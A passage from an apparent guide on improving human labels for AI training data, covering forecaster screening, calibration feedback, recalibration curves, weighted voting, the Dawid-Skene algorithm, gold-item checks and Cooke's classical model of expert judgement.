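The difference between 60% and 75% therefore matters fairly little when an organiser only wants to choose the better half of the applicants. Choosing only the best forecasters is harder. A third of known superforecasters scored outside the top quarter on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so an organiser who hired only from that quarter would turn them away.

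Much shorter tests do nearly as well. In a pilot with 170 people recruited on Facebook, Merkle and colleagues found that the full set of tasks took about 103 minutes and correlated 0.70 with accuracy, while a 17-minute selection correlated 0.61. Two of the most efficient tasks took two or three minutes each. The denominator neglect task tests whether large numbers mislead people, for instance into thinking 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10. The cognitive reflection task consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

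The researchers also used the pilot's results to work out what would have happened if a computer had chosen each person's next task based on their scores so far, as some university entrance tests do. The computer would have given most people the tasks in nearly the same order, so a fixed order would probably be almost as good.

The tasks were better at separating weak forecasters from average ones than average ones from the best, which makes them more suitable for screening than for ranking. All the study's forecasting questions asked for the future value of something with a past record, such as the change in food prices. Forecasting an FDA decision takes more reading and less extrapolation, so the correlation could well be lower for such questions. The organiser should supervise the tests, since an applicant at home could give the puzzles to an AI system.

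### What raters learn from their results

Once items resolve, the organiser can tell raters what happened, which is called outcome feedback. Calibration feedback compares many of a rater's forecasts with their outcomes, as in "You gave 40 drugs a 90% chance, and the FDA approved 28 of them."

A rater learns very little from a single outcome. Suppose a rater gives a drug a 90% chance of FDA approval, and the FDA approves it. Approval is only about 1.3 times as likely if the rater is well calibrated as it would be if just 70% of the drugs the rater puts at 90% were approved. But if only 28 of 40 such drugs are approved, that is strong evidence that the rater is overconfident, because a well-calibrated rater would see 28 or fewer approvals in less than one in 2,000 batches of 40.

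Laboratory experiments support this reasoning. Benson and Önkal (1992) found that telling probability forecasters only the outcomes did little to help them, while feedback on their calibration improved it. Stone and Opel (2000) had people make judgements about art history. Feedback on their performance improved their calibration but not their discrimination. Teaching them about art history improved their discrimination but also made them more overconfident.

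Discrimination is more valuable to an organiser than calibration, because a statistical correction can fix consistent overconfidence but can't add knowledge the rater lacked. So when raters have only a few hours for learning, it makes sense to spend most of that time on the subject and keep calibration feedback to a short monthly summary. The summary should leave out how much each forecast earned, since the students who saw what their reports had earned them became less honest.

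### Training in probabilistic reasoning

The Good Judgment Project tested whether a short course could make people better forecasters. Its training module, "CHAMPS KNOW", taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. For example, if the FDA approved 40 of the last 50 comparable drugs on time, a rater should start near 80%, then adjust for what is unusual about the current drug.

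Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that the module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group in a four-year series of tournaments. For a group that averages 0.20, this is an improvement of 0.012 to 0.022, about as large as the difference between Hana and Ivan. That is impressive for an hour's work, especially as the organiser gets it across the whole group.

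Other researchers have questioned the result. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the project's data with a model that estimates each person's underlying ability, and interpreted the benefits of training and teamwork differently after adding statistical controls. Schuler and colleagues, using their time-weighted score, also suggest that training and teamwork may not improve foresight as much as they appeared to under the original scores.

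Part of the benefit also seems to come from how people revise their forecasts, because the size of trained forecasters' updates helps to explain their better scores. Raters who never revise their forecasts might therefore gain less. An hour of training is still short enough to be worth trying, but the gain may be smaller than 11%.

A project needs a control group to check whether its training or feedback works. Suppose a group of raters has an average Brier score of 0.20, and an organiser gives extra feedback to the worst raters, who averaged 0.26 over 20 items. With the k of 0.31 from the earlier example, their next average will be about 0.22 even if they ignore the feedback. This apparent improvement of 0.04 is two to three times the benefit of the Good Judgment Project's training.

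The organiser can avoid the mistake by choosing at random which raters get the feedback first. If every rater forecasts 100 items and scores vary between raters as in the earlier example, detecting an improvement of 0.022 takes about 40 raters in each group, and detecting one of 0.012 takes about 140. Projects with fewer raters will have to rely on other people's experiments.

### Why a long wait weakens learning

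Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. When American forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They find out the next day whether it rained, and they make hundreds of similar forecasts a year. This feedback may not fully explain their calibration, since they also start from the output of computer models, but few other professions get so much feedback so quickly.

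Raters who forecast drug approvals get useful feedback much more slowly. Suppose a rater gives two drugs a week a 90% chance of approval and needs 40 results to see that this is too high. Those results take 21 weeks to collect if each drug is decided a week after its forecast, but about 42 weeks if the wait is five months. By then the rater has made 84 forecasts with the same error, and many of them will already have entered the training data.

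The delay also makes each result harder to learn from. By July, a rater may not remember why the drug looked promising in January, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to believe that the warning signs had been obvious. If the FDA has changed its policy since January, the lesson may no longer apply. Raters may also leave the project before they learn anything.

An organiser can reduce the problem by asking raters to write two or three sentences of reasoning with each forecast and showing them that reasoning again before revealing the outcome. Practice items that resolve within a few days give raters faster feedback on how they use probabilities. Items about past decisions give even faster feedback, provided that the raters don't already know the answers. Raters may be able to apply what they learn about expressing confidence to slower items, but they still need the results of those items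 to find out whether they understand the FDA.

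## Correcting and weighting raters' labels

Feedback can take months to change how a rater judges. Once enough items have resolved, the organiser can correct the labels directly by adjusting raters' stated probabilities and giving more weight to raters with better records.

### Recalibrating stated probabilities

Recalibration replaces a rater's stated probability with how often events happened after similar forecasts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a simple version. The organiser sorts past forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the share of events in each bin that happened, and uses that share in place of the stated probability. The organiser can do this for each rater, or for a whole group if individual records are too short.

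In the earlier example, the FDA approved only seven of the ten drugs that Carla put at 90%, so her 90% becomes 70%. The bins give no guidance if she now says 80%, which she has never done before, but a curve can fill the gap. A common choice multiplies the log odds of the report by a number b:

log odds of corrected forecast = b × log odds of report

A report of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 2.20. The log odds for 70% are 0.85, so b is 0.85/2.20, or about 0.39. Carla's new 80% has log odds of 1.39, which the curve reduces to 0.54, or 63%. b is below 1 for overconfident raters and above 1 for underconfident ones. Adding a constant to the right-hand side corrects a rater whose forecasts are all too high or too low.

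Ten drugs per bin is very little data, and a correction that fits chance patterns can do harm. Suppose events in a bin happen with probability p, the rater reports s, and the organiser has seen n past cases. Replacing s with the observed share improves the Brier score on average only if

(s − p)² > p(1 − p)/n

The left side is the error from the rater's miscalibration, and the right side is the error from chance variation in the observed share. If a rater says 90% when the true chance is 80%, the organiser needs more than 16 cases in that bin. If the true chance is 85%, the organiser needs more than 50.

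A curve needs less data because it uses all the forecasts, but Carla's b could still be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. It makes sense to start with the b that fits the whole group and move towards her own as her record grows, as shrinkage does with a rater's score. The organiser should then test the curve on newer items not used to fit it, and keep items about the same event on the same side of the split. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) derives an estimate of the likely gain using only the past record. Confidence that the gain is real grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many forecasts.

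Recalibration can also introduce errors when raters respond to feedback. If Carla learns from her monthly summary and begins to say 70% where she used to say 90%, the old curve will lower her accurate 70% to 58%. The organiser therefore has to refit the curve on recent items. The organiser should also base pay on the original report, because a rater paid for the corrected one would do best to report whatever number the curve converts to their actual belief.

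### Weighting raters' votes

Many raters give only a yes or no. Suppose Lena is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. She is then nine times as likely to say yes when the truth is yes as when it is no. For Marco and Nina, who are each right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. If raters make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply. When Lena says yes and the other two say no, the odds of yes are

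9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1

provided that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The majority is probably wrong, and Lena's answer has an 80% chance of being right.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of votes, in which each rater has the weight

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Lena's weight is 2.20, and Marco and Nina have 0.41 each, so it would take six raters like them to outvote her. If accuracy itself were the weight, Marco and Nina would wrongly outvote Lena, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no.

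When a rater is better at recognising one answer than the other, the organiser uses both of the rater's error rates. A yes multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by (1 − e₁)/e₀, and a no multiplies them by e₁/(1 − e₀). Suppose a rater catches 80% of the factual errors in AI answers (e₁ = 0.2) and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers (e₀ = 0.1). A flag from this rater multiplies the odds of an error by 8, and "no error" divides them by 4.5. If 20% of answers contain an error, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a flag raises them to 2 to 1.

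Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested weights of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events in a text happened first. The researchers estimated the weights from items with known answers and tested them on other items. Weighting raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on the event task. Each time, they used 95% of the items to estimate the weights, a far larger share than most organisers could check.

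Many of the workers had labelled only 20 items, which is too few for a reliable weight. A rater who got all 20 right would have an infinite weight. Snow and colleagues avoided this by adding one imaginary label for each possible response. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that starts each rater with the equivalent of about eight imaginary labels, 60% of them correct. A rater who got all 20 items right would then have an estimated accuracy of 89%.

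### When raters share their mistakes

Suppose nine raters, each right 70% of the time, say that the FDA will approve a drug, and Lena, who is right 90% of the time, says it won't. A weighted vote that assumes all ten make their mistakes independently puts the odds of approval at (7/3)⁹/9, or about 230 to 1. But if the nine all took their answer from the company's press release, together they provide only as much evidence as one rater, and the odds are (7/3)/9, or a 21% chance of approval.

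Resolved items can reveal whether raters tend to make the same errors. If two raters are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 9% of items. If both are wrong on 25%, they are probably relying on the same source or habit. The organiser can give such raters one joint vote, or fit all the weights together with a logistic regression of the outcomes on everyone's labels. The regression reduces the weight of raters who repeat each other, but it needs many more resolved items than estimating each rater's accuracy separately.

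When raters give probabilities, the best way to combine them also depends on how much evidence the raters share. If three raters all say 75% because they read the same report, the best combined forecast is 75%. If each has separate evidence and started from 50%, their odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 27 to 1, or 96%. Most groups are somewhere in between, which is why a plain average tends to be too cautious. In their study of forecasts without outcomes, Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the log odds and multiplying the result by two, a factor that earlier research had recommended. This turns three forecasts of 75% into 90%. An organiser with enough resolved items can use them to estimate their own factor.

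### Estimating error rates without outcomes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Ipeirotis (2011) breaks the algorithm down into four steps:

1. Guess the true answer to each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate each rater's error rates.
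3. Use the error rates to weight the votes and estimate the true answers again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities. If an item has a 70% chance of being a yes, it counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no when the algorithm estimates the error rates.

Suppose Lena, Marco and Nina label the same 100 items. All three agree on 34, Lena is outvoted on 18, and Marco and Nina are each outvoted on 24. For simplicity, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each rater is equally good at recognising both.

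| Estimate | Lena's accuracy | Marco's and Nina's accuracy | Chance that Lena is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (majority vote) | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| Second | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| Sixth | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The algorithm relies on the majority at first but gradually shifts to relying on Lena. This happens because Lena agrees with each of the others on 58 items, while Marco and Nina agree with each other on only 52. The most likely explanation is that Lena is usually right and the other two are often guessing. Dawid and Skene call their method "slow but sure", and here it needs hundreds of rounds to reach the final figures, though a computer can run them almost instantly.

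Small changes in how often the raters agree can change these estimates a lot. If Marco and Nina had agreed on 55 items instead of 52, Lena's estimated accuracy would have been 75% instead of 90%. With only 100 items, chance could easily produce a three-item difference.

Calculating a rater's error rate separately for each answer helps to expose raters who do no work. Ipeirotis gives the example of a worker who put almost every website in category G, including 99.9% of the sites that belonged there and 99.2% of those that belonged in category X. If most sites belong in G, this worker's overall accuracy is excellent. But the worker's G label multiplies the odds that a site belongs in G rather than X by only 0.999/0.992, or about 1.01, so it barely changes the algorithm's estimate.

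The algorithm fails completely when raters copy their answers from the same source. Suppose Marco and Nina, who are still right only 60% of the time, take all their answers from the same website. They now agree on every item, and each agrees with Lena 58% of the time. The algorithm estimates that Marco and Nina are always right and that Lena is right 58% of the time.

### Using resolved items as an anchor

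Knowing the outcomes of even a few items can reveal mistakes that comparing raters with each other would miss. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler analysed 155 students' guesses about the prices of 80 household products. All the students tended to guess too low. The guesses alone could not have shown this, because unbiased students would have made the same guesses if the products were cheaper. A few known prices are enough to measure the bias and correct it.

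The organiser anchors the algorithm by fixing the true answers to the resolved items and letting it estimate only the rest. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses a looser anchor, in which 400 human labels supply the starting values for the error rates. Its raters are two language models that classify code comments. With only two raters, some outside information is essential, because their disagreements don't show which one is wrong.

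The organiser must also decide how many known items each rater should label. For numerical estimates such as prices, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derive two rules of thumb. If the organiser scores raters only on the known items, the best number is roughly the square root of the rater's total workload, or about 10 items out of 100. If an algorithm also learns from the unknown items, fewer are needed, about five per rater in a project with 400 unknown items.

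The second rule is riskier. In one simulation, the researchers set the algorithm to treat biased raters as unbiased. It then needed almost half of each rater's items to be known items, and still did worse than the simpler method.

Both rules assume that time spent on known items is lost, since the organiser learns nothing new about them. With items that resolve later, the organiser can use the same forecast twice. A forecast made in January is useful immediately, and when the item resolves in July, the organiser can use it to test the rater.

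Fixing the answers to a few resolved items does not guarantee that the algorithm will detect mistakes the raters share, because thousands of unresolved items can outweigh the resolved ones. The organiser should therefore also check the algorithm's output. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to its answer whenever all the raters agree, but 8 of 50 such items resolve the other way. If the 99% were correct, this would happen less than once in a million times. The organiser can recalibrate the algorithm in the same way as an overconfident rater, and treat its unanimous answers as about 84% likely to be right.

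The answers that raters are scored against can be wrong. In another task in Snow and colleagues' study, workers had to identify the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their combined vote disagreed with the experts' answer key only once. The key listed "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers had correctly disagreed. A recorded outcome is worth checking again when good raters overwhelmingly contradict it. The organiser should also recheck some outcomes that the raters agreed with, since correcting only the disagreements would make the raters look better than they are.

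### What label noise does to a reward model

Weighting matters most if bad labels damage the model trained on them. Random errors do little damage until there are many of them, as the earlier experiment with swapped preferences showed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a reward model trained on data in which the researchers had replaced some labels with random ones.

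| Share of labels made random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

A systematic shift in the labels also made little difference. A rater who marks every answer one point too high still puts the answers in the right order, so this result may not hold for a rater who gives an extra point only to confident answers, because that can change the order.

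Wrong answers seem to do more harm when a model learns directly from an answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with some wrong answers in the key. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. This gives an organiser who plans to train on recorded outcomes another reason to check them.

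In real projects, errors are more common on some items than on others, so a single error rate for each rater may be too crude. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of clean labels to estimate error rates item by item. They train a network to estimate the chance that each label is wrong, adjusting it until the corrected labels, taken together with their texts, resemble the clean set as closely as possible. They then train the reward model with the same type of noise correction that adjusted a rater's score for the panel's errors.

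The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all items | Item-by-item correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

The better reward model also raised a small language model's safety score from 0.665 to 0.794 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

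The clean set was only 5% of the training data, so these results suggest that a few reliable labels can help a lot. But the errors were artificial. The researchers treated the labels in public datasets as correct, then flipped some of them according to another reward model's predictions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about mistakes already in the public labels, including any that raters shared. Resolved outcomes could serve as the clean set for verifiable judgements, but nobody can make a clean set for matters of taste.

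### Telling errors from differences of taste

Research on label noise often treats unusual tastes as errors. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two good replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They suppose the "true preference" is for practical help, so a preference for sympathy counts as a wrong label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps preferences at random to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", although these are different problems. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, are noisy. Some of those labels may well come from people who like different answers.

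An organiser can often tell the three apart by asking the same rater again, comparing the rater with others, and waiting for an outcome.

| | Same rater, asked again | Other raters | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Often changes the answer | Seldom make the same mistake | Contradicts the label |
| Systematic error | Repeats the answer | May share the mistake | Contradicts the label |
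| Difference of taste | Repeats the answer | Divide into lasting groups | Does not exist |

Collecting more labels per item reduces random error, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. It doesn't reduce a systematic error that raters share, and the organiser has to measure that error on items whose outcomes are known. Differences of taste don't need correction.

Treating differences in taste as errors can remove a minority's views from the labels. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and 30 always prefer the longer one. The Dawid and Skene algorithm will estimate that the 70 are always right and the 30 always wrong. It will then give the 30 negative weights and assign a probability of 100% to the shorter answer being better. A reward model trained on the original labels would at least learn the 70 to 30 split. The organiser should therefore run such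 algorithms only on verifiable judgements, and keep preference labels out of the raters' accuracy scores.

### How projects check raters in practice

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the current system relies on an "honor code" or on laborious checks by experts. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for example, screened its raters partly by their agreement with the researchers' own labels. Neither approach scores raters against an outcome observed later.

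Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold items and argue that a good one has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. They propose using an existing reward model to select the pairs of answers for which it predicts people's preference with the most confidence. Experts could then remove any doubtful pairs. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human labels for over 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs.

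They tested the idea with 90 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Some raters received gold items chosen this way, and others received obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Failing a realistic gold item was a better sign that a rater's other labels were poor than failing an obvious check. But the method selects easy pairs on which a reward model is already confident, so it can catch careless raters but doesn't show who is best at hard items. It could also penalise a careful rater who notices a mistake that the reward model and most people miss.

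A further problem is that raters offered a bonus for passing the gold items can work just hard enough to pass. In the researchers' model, using more gold items makes the result more predictable, which lets raters aim closer to the threshold. The uncertainty about who gets the bonus therefore shrinks much more slowly than in an ordinary statistical test. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold items.

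### How raters spot gold items

Raters who can recognise gold items can pass the test without doing the rest of the work properly. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a study of video quality comparisons in which some workers had apparently learned to find the expected answers in the video files' metadata. The researchers replaced the gold items with ones whose metadata did not match the expected answer, and rejected 38.8% of submissions as a result.

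Replacing the gold items overturned one of the study's findings. With the old items, which let through workers they were meant to exclude, workers rated lightly compressed videos 1.9 points worse than the originals on average. With the new items, the difference was only 0.1 points, which fits the theory that people can't see compression this light.

Raters can also find gold items by comparing the items they received, because an organiser has a limited supply of gold items and must reuse them. Suppose a project has 50 gold items and 10,000 ordinary ones, and each rater gets 10 gold items and 90 ordinary ones at random. If 20 raters pool their lists, an average gold item will appear on four of them, while an average ordinary item will appear on fewer than 0.2. About 29 gold items and almost no ordinary ones would appear on at least four lists. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*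 (2021) likewise warns against using only a few gold items in a large batch.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a system that automates this, with a browser plug-in that shares information through a central server. Workers in their experiment spent more time on items the system flagged as probable gold items, but they did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. People who install such a tool in order to cheat may behave differently.

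Items that resolve later are much harder to game in this way. In January nobody knows whether the FDA will approve the drug, so there is no answer for raters to find in a file or pass on to each other. The organiser can also score every forecast that resolves, so raters have no small set of test items to look for.

Raters can still tell which kinds of judgement will resolve. A rater who knows that only the forecasts count may research the drug carefully but pick at random when asked which answer is better written. The organiser can reduce this risk by having a slow judge check a random sample of the factual claims that no event will settle, and by using the repeated pairs described earlier to check preferences.

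## Relying on a rater's record where no outcome will come

A project might score a rater on 200 drug forecasts and then apply the resulting weight to thousands of the rater's other labels, such as whether a summary is fair or whether a new type of drug will prove safe over twenty years. Most of the value of a track record depends on this step, but organisers can test it least because those labels have no outcomes to check against.

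### The carry-over argument

People who forecast drug approvals well probably read carefully, know some medicine and recognise the limits of what they know. Those qualities should also help them with questions that nobody can check. But a rater's record on checked items is a guide to their work on unchecked ones only if both kinds of item are similar and require the same skill, and the rater works as hard and has the same reasons to be honest on both.

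Raters' skill on items with known outcomes may not carry over to unchecked items, because a good record may come from narrow knowledge. A rater who has noticed that the FDA usually decides by its deadline will forecast well without being any better at judging whether a summary of a trial is fair. Let c be the correlation between raters' skill on checked items and their skill on unchecked ones. In the earlier example, Kate's record on 200 items put her about 0.033 ahead of the group after shrinkage. If raters' skill varies equally on both kinds of item, her expected lead on the unchecked items is c × 0.033, or about 0.016 if c is 0.5.

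Nobody can measure c for items that never resolve, but the organiser can measure it between kinds of item that do, for instance by correlating raters' scores on drug approvals with their scores on medicine shortages. If the correlation falls quickly as the topics become less similar, a rater's record deserves little weight on items that differ even more.

Raters' effort is a bigger worry, because they can often tell which items will resolve. Suppose Olga works equally hard on every item, while Pavel works only on the items that count towards his score and guesses on the rest.

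| Rater | Accuracy on scored items | Weight from the record | Accuracy on unscored items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 80% | 1.39 | 80% |
| Pavel | 90% | 2.20 | 50% |

Each rater's weight is the log odds of their accuracy on the scored items. When the two raters disagree on an unscored item, the organiser follows Pavel and is wrong 80% of the time. Random checks by a slow judge would discourage this, but only on items that the judge could settle.

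Raters can have different incentives on scored and unscored items even when they put the same effort into both. A proper score penalizes a slanted forecast, but a rater who owns shares in the drug company can slant an unscored label without penalty. Weighting raters by their record makes this worse, because a rater could build a good record on the scored items to gain influence over the rest. Reciprocal scoring can attach pay to questions with no outcome, though it rewards agreement with another team.

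### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have relied for decades on experts' accuracy carrying over from questions with known outcomes to questions without them. Roger Cooke and colleagues developed the classical model in the late 1980s to combine experts' judgements on questions with little data. Analysts have used it to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, and during the eruption on Montserrat from 1995 to 2018.

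Each expert answers the target questions and a set of seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, the expert gives three numbers that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

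The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. If p is the expected share in a bin and s is the share the analyst finds over N seed questions, the analyst computes

2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

The score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a higher score is better.

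An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst sets a plausible range for each question, slightly wider than all the experts' answers. If u is the fraction of that range that falls in a bin, the information score is

sum of p ln(p/u)

averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the plausible range and rises as the expert's ranges get narrower.

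The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. In the usual version, the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about how many drugs various agencies will approve, and the plausible range for each question is 0 to 50. For simplicity, each expert gives the same three numbers for every question. The cutoff is 0.05.

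| Expert | Numbers given | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 15, 25, 35 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 96% |
| Sam | 5, 25, 45 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Tess | 20, 25, 30 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0% |

Tess is the most informative, but six of the ten answers fell outside Tess's ranges, when only one should have. Calibration usually has the most influence on the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) write in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that it typically varies about ten-thousandfold within a panel of five experts. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, they report that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

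Ten seed questions are little evidence for such strong weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. One unexpected event can also affect the answers to several seed questions, which *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tries to correct for. If a government shutdown pushes the true answers to four of Rosa's ten questions below her ranges, and the other six are split evenly between the two middle bins, her calibration score drops from 0.83 to 0.008 and she loses all her weight.

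Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Colson and Cooke reply that the weights, with their cutoff, are strictly proper in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows. This long-run property gives limited assurance when there are only ten seed questions.

### Whether the weights beat equal weighting

The alternative to Cooke's model is to give every expert the same weight. Comparing the two on the seed questions that set the weights would favour Cooke's model, so researchers hold some seed questions back. Colson and Cooke computed the weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study, tested both methods on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke's model had the higher combined score (calibration × information) in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without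 uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test and found the same in 42 of 49 studies.

Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges. The resulting forecasts were considerably more informative than the equally weighted ones, though slightly less well calibrated. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

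Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen held back one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across a sample of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

Cooke objects that holding back one question at a time biases these tests against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst holds back a tail to test the forecast on, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast becomes 68% heads. If the analyst holds back a head, it becomes 68% tails. The weighted forecast therefore favours the wrong side all ten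 times. This is a real flaw in the test, though the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

A complaint that is harder to dismiss is that the early comparisons judged the weights by the model's own scores, which may have favoured the model, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. Holding back questions does not fix this. A more neutral measure is how close the middle of the forecast comes to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite a study by Eggstaff and colleagues in which performance weights came closer in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions, although those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies many times.

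The improvement is modest. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error of a plain average of experts' middle estimates was 65% larger than that of performance-weighted distributions and 46% larger than that of equally weighted ones. Moving from equal to performance weights cut the error by only about 12%, and those weights were fitted to the same questions used to measure the error. Most of the gain over the plain average came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions.

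Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, an earlier draft, also tested whether experts differ in skill. For each of 49 studies, they created 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. The differences in skill are therefore real, but the weights can still be unreliable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, seven experts could each receive either no weight or all of it, depending on which 13 questions were used to set the weights.

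All of this evidence concerns seed questions. Analysts rarely observe the answers to the target questions, which is why they need experts. The tests support using an expert's record on some seed questions to predict their performance on others in the same field. Whether that record also predicts performance on the target questions depends on how closely the seed questions resemble them, which analysts have to judge.

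### Short-run accuracy and distant outcomes

Researchers can score forecasts about the distant future if they wait long enough. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues took forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored them in 2022. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

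| Topic | Average Brier score of specialists | Average Brier score of others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters, while specialists in border disputes had no advantage. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for border disputes as for proliferation. This fits the idea that real knowledge of a topic lasts, and that a reputation in a field doesn't guarantee such knowledge.

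The study is only indirect evidence about track records, because it counted anyone whose career involved the topic as a specialist, regardless of their past accuracy. The samples were also tiny. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were specialists, and all the changes in nuclear status came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

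The 1997 group also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. But giving the specialists more weight would hardly change the forecasts for 50 and 100 years, because the two groups agree. A single event could also have reversed their ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. When an event is rare, everyone who gave it a low probability scores well in the years without it, including those whose probability was too low.

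The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* comes closer to directly testing whether a rater's record carries over to questions without outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about threats to humanity, some resolving within three years and others running to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute compared people's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

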